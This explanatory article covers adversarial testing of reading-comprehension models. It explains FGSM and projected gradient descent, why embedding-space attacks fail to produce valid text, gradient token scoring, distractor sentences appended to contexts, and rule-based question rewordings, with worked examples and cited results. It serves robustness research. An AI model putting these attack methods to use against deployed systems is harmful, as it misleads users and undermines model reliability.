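# Adversarial Changes to Questions and Contexts: Why Image Attacks Do Not Carry Over to Text

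## Background: reading-comprehension models and attacks on images

In extractive question answering, a model receives a question and a passage of text, called the context, and returns the answer span, the stretch of the passage that answers the question. A model can often find the right span by matching a few words of the question, so a good score on ordinary test questions is weak evidence that it has understood the passage. Testers therefore make deliberate changes, called perturbations, to the question or the context and check whether the model still answers correctly.

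Many methods for choosing perturbations are based on attacks on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Those attacks can each be written in one line, and they rely on a property of pictures that has no good counterpart in text.

### SQuAD and its two scores

The standard dataset for the task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions in their own words and highlight the smallest segment that answered each one, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer span is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to notice that "under" introduces a cause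 here, not a location.

A model answering a SQuAD question must choose from every possible span in the passage, without a list of answer choices. A passage of 150 words has 11,325 spans. In the original version, every question has an answer somewhere in its passage, so a model trained on it always returns an answer. SQuAD 2.0 adds over 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage.

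Two scores compare the model's answer with the reference answers that people gave. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to any reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer):

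$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The official scoring script lower-cases both answers and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them. Hugging Face's *compute score* is a copy of this script.

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues cite this pair as a typical disagreement between two human annotators. Without the article "the", the reference has four words and the model's answer has two, both of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several references, the script keeps the highest F1, and the reported score is the average over all questions.

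These disagreements explain why people do not score 100%. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one annotator's answers as predictions and the others' as references, humans scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Human F1 is 91.22% on the revised version 1.1. Models passed that figure in September 2018 and reached 95.38% in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Scores on ordinary SQuAD questions long ago stopped separating good models from better ones, which is part of the appeal of altered questions.

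Exact match and F1 suit models that copy a span out of the passage much better than chat-style models, which write an answer in their own words. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people grade 1,288 answers from eight chat-style models. Exact match correlated with the human grades at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while a language model acting as judge reached 0.85. If the reference is "38" and the model writes "38 years", exact match is 0. In an adversarial test, exact match can therefore drop from 1 to 0 after a perturbation just because the model phrased the same answer differently.

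### How a model scores an answer

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows the usual design, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set it out in full. The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A program can represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 30,000 numbers in which the token's own position holds a 1 and every other position holds a 0. The model also stores a matrix $W$ with one row per token. Multiplying the one-hot vector $o$ by this matrix picks out a single row:

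$$e = oW$$

That row is the token's embedding, and in the smaller version of BERT it consists of 768 numbers learned in training. Each number can take any value, but there are only 30,000 rows, so nearly every point in the 768-dimensional space corresponds to no token.

BERT packs the question and the passage into one sequence with a separator between them. It adds two vectors to each token's embedding, one for the token's position and one for which of the two texts it came from. A stack of layers then mixes information between positions, so each token $i$ has a final vector $T_i$ that depends on the whole question and the whole passage.

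To find the answer, the model needs just two more learned vectors, $S$ for the start and $E$ for the end. The probability that the answer starts at token $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and the sum runs over the tokens of the passage. The end has the same formula with $E$ in place of $S$. A span from $i$ to $j$ scores $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. For SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues add a "no answer" score, and the model returns a span only if the best one beats that score by a set margin.

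Suppose a passage is cut down to three tokens, "falls under gravity". In the notation of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), each token gets a start score $s_i$ and an end score $e_i$. The made-up start scores are 0.5, 1 and 4, and the end scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 5. The span "gravity" gets 4 + 5 = 9 and "under gravity" gets 1 + 5 = 6, so the model returns "gravity". The start probability of "gravity" is about 0.93 and its end probability is about 0.98.

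Training adjusts the model to make the correct start and end more probable by lowering the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the correct start's probability plus the negative logarithm of the correct end's probability. In the toy case, the loss is about 0.09. If the model had given the correct start and end a probability of 0.1 each, the loss would be 4.6.

The loss depends on the input as well as the model's parameters, and an attack also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per input number, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can compute this gradient too. A gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the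 example to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples.

For text, one can compute this gradient with respect to the embedding (768 entries per token) or the one-hot vector (30,000 entries per token). Both calculations work, but they treat the entries as if they could take any value. A one-hot entry of 0.3 for "gravity", for example, does not correspond to any word a person could type.

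### The recipe for images

An image classifier receives a picture $x$ as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each category. Its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct category, is high when the model gives $y$ a low probability. An attacker picks a bound $\varepsilon$ and may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to spend this allowance, the fast gradient sign method:

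$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, then raises each pixel by $\varepsilon$ where the gradient is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ where the gradient is negative. The best-known example uses a photograph of a panda and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it a gibbon.

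Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, then moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For a picture with 150,000 values and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is 10.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.007$, even though each value contributes very little. Neural networks are not linear, but they argue that these networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the method with $\varepsilon$ at 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

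One big step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same all the way, which it often doesn't. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the obvious repair: take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and clip any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this procedure under the name projected gradient descent, starting it from random points within the bound. In symbols,

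$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the projection, meaning the clipping just described. Take a pixel with value 0.50, a bound of 0.03 and a step of 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. If the sign of the gradient then flips, the pixel moves down to 0.52.

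Projected gradient descent is a local search, so it could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from two small image datasets, but it helped make the method the default test for image models.

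### The assumption underneath, and why text needs a check

The attacker keeps the original label $y$ without anyone checking the altered picture, and counts every other output as an error. This assumes that a change within $\varepsilon$ cannot alter what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reasonable argument for this assumption when $\varepsilon$ is very small. An 8-bit image discards all information finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

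At larger bounds, the assumption that a small change preserves the label fails even for images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. People read a different digit in 88% of cases. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label for 87% of test digits under any change within that bound. It agreed with the human readers on just 12% of the hand-altered images because it kept predicting the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task, so there is no general shortcut for inferring from a small change that the label is preserved,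 whether the input is an image or something else.

An attacker can reduce $\varepsilon$ if a change to an image is too large, but even the smallest possible edit to a text may change its meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. Nearly all the words match, but the sentences report different events. Similarly, if a tester replaces "gravity" with "pressure" in the rain passage, a model that then answers "pressure" has read the context correctly. A tester who kept "gravity" as the reference answer would wrongly record a successful attack.

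A text test therefore needs valid examples, meaning altered questions and contexts for which a careful human still gives the recorded answer. Jia and Liang require any adversary to produce examples that are valid and that stay close to the original in some sense. They also distinguish two faults that a valid example can expose. A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when the meaning does not, which is the fault that image attacks exploit. It is overstable if it fails to distinguish meanings that call for different answers, for instance by treating the Tadakatsu sentence as a fact about Tesla.

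How a tester finds damaging examples depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the tester has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which both image formulas require. In a black-box attack, the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The model may return a single answer or a probability for every candidate answer, and the probabilities make a search much easier.

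Validity also doesn't determine whether an altered input resembles the training data. An input is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data by some stated measure. The measure has to be stated because an input can be ordinary by one measure and bizarre by another. Xu and colleagues note that attacked inputs need not follow the distribution of natural data. A valid input can be out-of-distribution, since people can agree on the label of a picture that would never turn up in a dataset. The "pressure" edit produces ordinary English but is invalid because the reference answer is wrong.

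Altered text can differ from the training data in three ways. In the most drastic, the input contains a vector that matches no token. Image attacks tend to produce such vectors when applied directly to embeddings. The result is not text, so no user could submit it.

Jia and Liang built one attack that uses search to choose ten words, without regard for grammar, and appends them to the context. The result is gibberish, but every token is in the vocabulary and a user could type it.

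The remaining case, fluent text whose combination with its question is rare in training, is harder to spot. Jia and Liang used a paragraph about Peyton Manning, the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The paragraph names the previous record holder as John Elway, who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. To the end of it they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model changed its answer from Elway to Dean. The added sentence is a distractor, meaning that it resembles the question but does not answer it. It would pass a grammar check, but its pairing with the question is odd because Wikipedia paragraphs seldom end with a near copy of the reader's question in which every detail is slightly off. Distractors still affect more recent models. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question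 Answering Robustness*, trained ELECTRA-base, a model about the size of the smaller BERT, on ordinary SQuAD. It scored 85.46% exact match on ordinary questions and 68.90% on contexts with distractors of this type. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) documents that much larger reasoning models also lose accuracy when distractors enter their context.

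## Why an image attack on word vectors does not yield a sentence

Words are not numbers, but their embeddings are, so the obvious way to attack a text model is to treat each embedding as if it were a row of pixels. The tester computes the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding $e$ and moves the embedding a step in the direction that raises the loss. The result then has to become text again, so the tester looks for the token with the nearest embedding:

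$$e' = e + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_e L), \qquad v' = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \lVert e' - E(v) \rVert$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $E(v)$ is the embedding of token $v$, and the bars denote Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The lookup on the right is a projection, like the clipping in projected gradient descent, because it replaces a forbidden point with the closest permitted one. Clipping only brings pixels outside the bound back to it, but the token lookup can undo the whole step or move the vector a long way.

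### The recipe on a four-word vocabulary

Suppose a tester attacks the word "moved" in the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880", using a made-up vocabulary in which each embedding has two numbers. The embedding of "moved" is (1.0, 0.2), and the sign of the gradient there is (+1, −1). A step of 0.1 leads to (1.1, 0.1), and a step of 1.0 leads to (2.0, −0.8).

| Token | Embedding | Distance after a step of 0.1 | Distance after a step of 1.0 |
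|---|---|---|---|
| moved | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| relocated | (1.3, 0.5) | 0.45 | 1.48 |
| fled | (0.4, 0.9) | 1.06 | 2.33 |
| Chicago | (2.5, −1.0) | 1.78 | 0.54 |

After the small step, the nearest token is still "moved", so the sentence does not change. After the large step, the nearest token is "Chicago", and the sentence becomes "Tesla Chicago to the city of Chicago in 1880".

The changeover comes at a step of about 0.68. No step size returns "relocated", the only word that would have kept the meaning. The line from "moved" to "relocated" is at a right angle to the step, so the squared distance from the moving point to "relocated" is always 0.18 more than to "moved".

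Taking many small steps, the usual fix for images, doesn't help. If the tester runs the lookup after every step of 0.1, the lookup returns "moved" each time, so the next step starts from the same place with the same gradient. If the tester runs the lookup only at the end and the gradient keeps its sign, the seventh step crosses the changeover and the answer is "Chicago" again.

The example of four words in two dimensions oversimplifies the dilemma. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a medium-sized step will sometimes land on a usable word, although nothing in the procedure favours usable words.

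### Why the lookup fails

Most vectors between tokens correspond to no text, and rounding does not solve this problem for text as it does for images. Rounding a pixel value to one of the 256 levels of an 8-bit image moves it by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program can round each pixel independently. The program cannot round an embedding one number at a time, because all the numbers together have to match a single token. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) noted in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that the conversion of a picture into model inputs is linear and differentiable, so a change to the inputs maps directly back to the picture, but that the conversion of words is neither.

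Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token vectors to its nearest neighbour. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate, which is also how $\varepsilon$ measures a change to a picture. The smallest distance is 0.030 and the median is 0.106. For 80% of tokens, the distance is between 0.072 and 0.134, so there is no large crowded region where tiny steps would be enough to reach another token.

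If the lookup uses the same measure, it always returns the original token when the change is smaller than half the distance to that token's nearest neighbour. In BERT-tiny, a change below 0.015 therefore cannot turn any token into another, and for a token with the median distance the threshold is 0.053. The thresholds would be different for a lookup by Euclidean distance or for another model.

These gaps also spoil the gradient's prediction. A gradient describes the loss close to the point where the tester computed it. For a move $\delta$, the linear estimate is

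$$L(e + \delta) \approx L(e) + \delta \cdot \nabla_e L$$

and its leading error grows with the square of the length of $\delta$. BERT-tiny's median gap is about 100 times a perturbation of 0.001, the smaller of the two sizes that Zhang and colleagues mainly tested on the model. Over a move 100 times as long, the predicted change in the loss grows by a factor of 100 and the leading error by a factor of 10,000. By the time the vector reaches another word, the loss may have gone down instead of up.

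Even a near neighbour can be a bad replacement, because distance between embeddings is not the same as difference in meaning. A speech-recognition model in *NN-grams* (2016) learned embeddings for Italian words. The nearest neighbour of "Roma" is "Bologna", at a distance of 1.08, followed by "Milano" at 1.09 and "Firenze" at 1.15. All three are closer to "Roma" than "telefono" (telephone) is to its own abbreviation, "tel", at 1.34. Replacing "Roma" with "Bologna" in a passage could easily change the correct answer to a question about it.

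We would expect this from how models learn embeddings. Words that fit the same contexts end up close together, and names of cities fit many of the same contexts. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the distance between two embeddings bounds how dissimilar the tokens are, but the bounds are inaccurate if one of the tokens is rare. The lookup can also return a junk token. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that, under Euclidean distance, the "hubs", vocabulary items that are near neighbours of a great many others, were junk tokens with no plausible similarity to most of their neighbours.

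*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the bound $\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon$ with $d(x, x') \le \gamma$, where the tester has to supply the distance $d$. This is easy for DNA, where $d$ is zero if two sequences encode the same protein and infinite otherwise. Language has no table of which sentences mean the same thing, so for text the paper uses word vectors built to capture "synonymity, not relatedness", and also requires the altered text to have a probability similar to the original's under a language model.

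Even after the lookup has produced real tokens, the model may not receive them. The tester writes the tokens out as text, and the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may cut that text differently. Suppose the attack selects "re" and "located" and the vocabulary also contains "relocated" as a single token. The tokenizer will probably choose the single token, so the model never receives the two vectors that the tester optimised. Every later token also moves one position earlier, which changes the position vector that BERT adds to it. *SmoothLLM* (2023) notes the same difficulty for edits to characters, which are likely to change the number of tokens. The way text is split also affects the model's behaviour. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) treats alternative splits of the same text as an attack, and reports that training on varied splits makes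 a model less vulnerable to them.

### Early attempts

Papernot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network, a type that reads text one word at a time. They had trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative, using a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. They could not set those numbers freely because only finitely many embeddings are legitimate, so their algorithm swaps one word directly for another without first moving to an intermediate point. It picks a word in the review and uses the gradient to find, for each coordinate, the direction that lowers the probability of the current label. It then replaces the word with the dictionary word whose coordinates differ from the original's most nearly in those directions, and repeats until the label flips.

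In the toy vocabulary, the signs of the difference from "moved" are (+, +) for "relocated", (−, +) for "fled" and (+, −) for "Chicago". Only "Chicago" matches the direction of the attack, so this rule also selects it. Comparing signs guarantees that the result is a real word, but it doesn't account for how far away the word is.

The attack changed the network's classification of all 2,000 reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of an average of 71.06. One example turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A person would still call this a negative review, but the sentence is now ungrammatical. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work. Their perfect success rate comes from the training reviews, which the network classified with 100% accuracy, compared with 78.21% on unseen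 reviews.

A year later, *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) reported a similar result with the fast gradient sign method. The method changed a classifier's label for a short description of a motorcycle from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but it made the description unreadable. Changing only the few characters with the largest gradients still produced unnatural text.

In 2018, Gong and colleagues proposed the full method, which moves the word vectors by a step and then looks up the nearest words. The most informative test of it is in *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020). They attacked classifiers of Yelp reviews, trying step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, and tuned each attack until accuracy fell to roughly the same level. For the reviews that fooled the classifier, they then compared how much of the text was left using BLEU, which scores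 word overlap with the original from 0 to 100.

One recurrent classifier scored 96.8% on unaltered reviews of up to 50 tokens. The fast gradient sign method with a nearest-word lookup reduced its accuracy only to 93.0%, but BLEU had already dropped to 34.6. When the same method reduced accuracy to 72.7%, BLEU fell to 2.7, so almost none of the original wording remained. HotFlip, a gradient attack designed for text, reduced accuracy to 75.3% with a BLEU of 80.0.

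The dilemma from the toy example is clearest in Xu, Zhong and colleagues' results for a convolutional network, a design borrowed from image models. Here they used a variant of the attack that steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. With a gentle setting, BLEU was 89.0, but accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.4%. A setting strong enough to bring accuracy down to 82.6% cut BLEU to 20.6. They concluded that mapping perturbed embeddings directly to words does not work for language. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) attributes the "word salad" to the method treating every token as equally vulnerable and replacing them all.

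The gradient evidently still carries information about which changes would do damage, though the lookup loses much of it. *TextBugger* (2018) compared the same image attack with random edits on two sets of film reviews and three classifiers. Changing a random 10% of the words fooled the classifiers at most 2.7% of the time. The image attack succeeded on 25.0% to 41.1% of reviews while changing between 4.3% and 10.6% of the words, so in this version the lookup must have returned most words unchanged. TextBugger's own attack, which finds the important words first and then makes small edits to them, succeeded on 80.2% to 95.2%.

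The problem persists in larger models. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimised two adversarial embeddings independently and blended them in varying proportions. When each blend was projected to its nearest tokens, the attack's loss rose sharply and stayed high, even for the two unblended embeddings, because the projection moved the vectors too far for the attack to work.

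A trained decoder can replace the lookup. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) encodes the whole input as a vector, applies one fast gradient sign step to it, and decodes the result into a new sequence of tokens. The decoder always produces text, but it learned to reconstruct unaltered inputs, so its output for an altered vector may not keep the original meaning.

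### Scoring real tokens instead

The gradient becomes more useful if the tester applies it to the tokens that exist, without stepping to a point between them. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, tried both approaches when they searched for short token sequences that cause errors on many inputs. For the first, they used a form of projected gradient descent: take a small step on the embedding, then find the Euclidean nearest token. For the second, they gave every token $v$ in the vocabulary a linear score, building on HotFlip:

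$$\text{score}(v) = (E(v) - e) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

This is the linear estimate from above with $\delta$ set to the exact difference between the two embeddings. It converged faster than projected gradient descent, and Wallace and colleagues used it in all their experiments. They don't report how much faster it was, and the result doesn't show that projected gradient descent would never have converged.

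The toy vocabulary suggests why a small step followed by a lookup was slower. That method returned "moved", so the word did not change. Let the gradient at "moved" be (0.3, −0.2), which has the signs used earlier. "Chicago" then scores 0.69, "relocated" 0.03, "moved" 0 and "fled" −0.32. Because the score ranks every word, a tester who wants to raise the loss can reject "Chicago" as ungrammatical and try "relocated" next. The score is still a poor estimate of the change in loss over such distances, and a small positive value like 0.03 may well be wrong. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the model on the best-scoring candidates to measure the actual loss.

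### Discrete tokens inside an image model

Some recent image models also convert their input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which makes it possible to test whether discrete tokens protect a model from gradient attacks. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked several of these models in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*.

In these models, an encoder network turns the picture $x$ into a series of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook:

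$$q_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert$$

where $e_k$ is the $k$-th entry. This is the same nearest-token lookup that ruins the text attack. It is also a nuisance for gradients, since a tiny shift in $h_i$ usually leaves $q_i$ unchanged, which makes the gradient through the lookup zero almost everywhere.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues had two ways around this. In attacks on the whole model, they used a straight-through estimator, which performs the lookup when computing the output but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. They also designed an attack that needs only the encoder and no labels. It looks for the change $\delta$, within the usual bound on each pixel, that pushes the vectors as far as possible from where they started:

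$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(x + \delta) - h_i(x) \rVert^2$$

A vector that moves far enough crosses into the territory of another codebook entry, and the token changes.

The discrete tokens gave almost no protection against attacks on the whole model. FuseLIP, which represents pictures and text together, averaged 77.3% across four classification and retrieval datasets. Its average fell to 4.0% when each pixel could change by at most 2/255, and to 0.6% at 4/255. A classifier built on another tokenizer, UniTok, fell from 84.1% to 0.0% at 2/255. A language model that uses UniTok to answer questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 10.0% at 2/255 and to 6.4% at 4/255.

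The attack works because the image attacker never has to reverse the lookup. The attacker changes pixels, which are continuous for practical purposes, and the model converts them into tokens, so a picture that produces those tokens already exists. A text attacker who has moved an embedding still has to find a text that would produce the new vector. Discreteness hinders an attack at the input, where the attacker has to make the change, but has little effect further inside the model.

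Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many tokens changed. In two versions of FuseLIP, attacks that failed to cause an error still changed an average of 125 and 126 of the 128 tokens. The number of changed tokens is therefore a bad measure of damage in these models. It would be an odd measure for text too, because replacing 125 of a passage's 128 tokens produces a different passage.

### Who can change what

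A person who types questions into a deployed system can choose only characters. An attacker with access to the model's parameters has the same restriction if the result has to be text. Papernot and colleagues assumed full white-box access and still had to search a dictionary. An attacker with this access can use gradients to help pick promising words, and can submit the finished text to a different model whose parameters are hidden.

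A tester who runs the model on their own machine can bypass the tokenizer and feed in vectors directly. This removes the lookup, so the image attack works unchanged. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) compares the two kinds of access. An attacker who may append $m$ tokens to a prompt chooses from a finite set that grows exponentially with $m$. With a vocabulary of 30,000, ten tokens give about $6 \times 10^{44}$ possibilities. An attacker with access to embeddings may instead add a vector $\delta_i$ of limited size to each token's embedding, so that the input becomes $E(v_1) + \delta_1, \dots, E(v_n) + \delta_n$, and can find good values with a few signed gradient steps. These perturbations are attractive for training because they take little compute to find.

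Zhang and colleagues certified that 95 of 100 film-review sentences would keep BERT-tiny's label under any change of up to 0.002 to each number in the embeddings. The two closest tokens are 15 times further apart than that, so the certificate doesn't cover even one word substitution. They say explicitly that they target continuous perturbations, not word swaps, and describe this as the standard approach in earlier work on verifying transformers, the model family that includes BERT.

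Widening the bound creates the opposite problem. In the toy vocabulary, a bound of 0.3 around "moved" is just wide enough to include "relocated", but it also includes every vector in between. A model might fail at (1.2, 0.1), which corresponds to no word, and answer correctly for both real words. The tester would have found a weakness in the model's arithmetic that no user can trigger by typing. A report of an embedding attack should therefore give both the size of the perturbation and the distance between neighbouring tokens, in the same measure, and should call the failing inputs vectors rather than questions or passages.

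## Changing questions and contexts by rule

A tester who edits the words directly doesn't have to turn a vector back into text. Testers usually make these edits by writing rules whose effect on the correct answer they can predict. They can apply the rules to the question or to the context, and this choice largely determines which fault the test can find.

Neither rewording the question nor adding a related but irrelevant sentence to the context should change the correct answer. Rewording tests for oversensitivity, while the added sentence tests for overstability, because a model that answers from it has mistaken a statement about something else for the answer.

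*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019) uses a two-sentence passage that is convenient for comparing such edits. It begins "New York is the largest city in America since 1790s". According to the second sentence, Philadelphia had the largest population in the 1780s. The question is "Which city in America is the largest in 1790s?" The table below shows two of the paper's edits to the question, plus an invented distractor about Montreal.

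| Edit | Correct answer afterwards | Fault if the model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| In the question, "America" becomes "the U.S." and "1790s" becomes "the nineties of the 18th century" | New York | Oversensitivity |
| The context gains "Montreal was the largest city in Canada in the 1890s" | New York | Overstability, if the model answers "Montreal" |
| In the question, "1790s" becomes "1780s" | Philadelphia | Overstability, if the model still answers "New York" |

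The rewording replaces both key terms in the question and the date edit replaces a single digit, but only the date edit changes the correct answer.

The date edit still works if the tester also changes the recorded answer to Philadelphia. But someone has to work out the new answer for every question edited this way, so most rule-based tests keep the answer fixed. Zhou and colleagues also replace "America" with "Canada". The passage doesn't answer the new question, so a model trained on the original SQuAD cannot pass that test.

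Zhou and colleagues attribute both faults to embeddings. "America" and "Canada" have similar embeddings, so swapping them barely changes the model's representation of the question. The phrases "1790s" and "nineties of the 18th century" mean the same thing but have very different representations.

### Search-and-replace rules for questions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for small rewordings that cause errors on many questions at once. They generate candidates by machine translation, sending a question into Portuguese and French and back into English. Let $P(x'|x)$ be the probability that this round trip turns the question $x$ into the wording $x'$. Their score for how well $x'$ keeps the meaning is

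$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

The denominator is the probability of getting the original wording back. Without it, scores for different questions would not be comparable. If a question has ten perfect rewordings that share the probability equally, each gets at most 0.1, and a mediocre rewording of some other question might get the same. Ribeiro and colleagues count $x'$ as equivalent if $S$ is at least 0.0008, a threshold they fitted to crowdworkers' judgements. This is permissive, since a rewording can be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass.

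The program submits the rewordings to the model until the answer changes. It needs only the model's answers, so this is a black-box attack. Suppose the answer changes when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?" The shortest rule that describes the edit is "What → Which", but that rule would also produce "Which is he doing?" The program therefore proposes narrower versions as well, which include the next word ("What color → Which color") or its part of speech ("What NOUN → Which NOUN"). It discards rules that it expects to keep the meaning less than 90% of the time. From the rest it picks a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules that makes the following total as large as possible:

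$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R} \; S(x, r(x)) \cdot \text{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Here $r(x)$ is the question after applying rule $r$, and SEA is 1 if the new wording counts as equivalent and changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Each question adds to the total only through its best rule, so a rule that breaks the same questions as another adds little or nothing. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so the program repeatedly adds the rule that raises the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. A person then reviews the rules and rejects any that change the meaning.

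For reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues tested BiDAF, a recurrent model from 2016. The percentages below are out of the questions that BiDAF answered correctly before the edit.

| Rule | Example of an edited question | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "?" → "??" | How long is the Rhine?? | 3% |
| "What is" or "What has" → "What's" | What's been the result of this publicity? | 2% |
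| "What" + verb → "So what" + verb | So what is a new trend in teaching? | 2% |
| "What" + past-tense verb → "And what" + verb | And what was Kenneth Swezey's job? | 2% |
| "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | 1% |

Adding a second question mark changed BiDAF's answer about the length of the Rhine from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". No reader would treat "??" as a different question, so this is a very clear case of oversensitivity. However, each rule has a small effect, so a tester who tried only one would conclude that the model was nearly stable.

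The count is also all-or-nothing. In the publicity example, the correct answer is "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct", and the model answers the edited question with "teacher misconduct". F1 would give that answer partial credit, about 0.57. Counting it as fully wrong seems right here, because the shortened answer makes the misconduct itself a result of the publicity.

Human review of the rules is essential. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to judge 20 rules for a model that answers questions about pictures. All 20 had passed the automatic filter, but on average the reviewers accepted only 8.69 and judged that the rest changed the meaning. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in". The accepted rules broke 14.2% of the model's correct answers, compared with 3.0% for rules the same people wrote by hand. Reviewing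 the 20 rules took about ten minutes, and writing rules took about 17. Ribeiro and colleagues did not repeat this study for reading comprehension.

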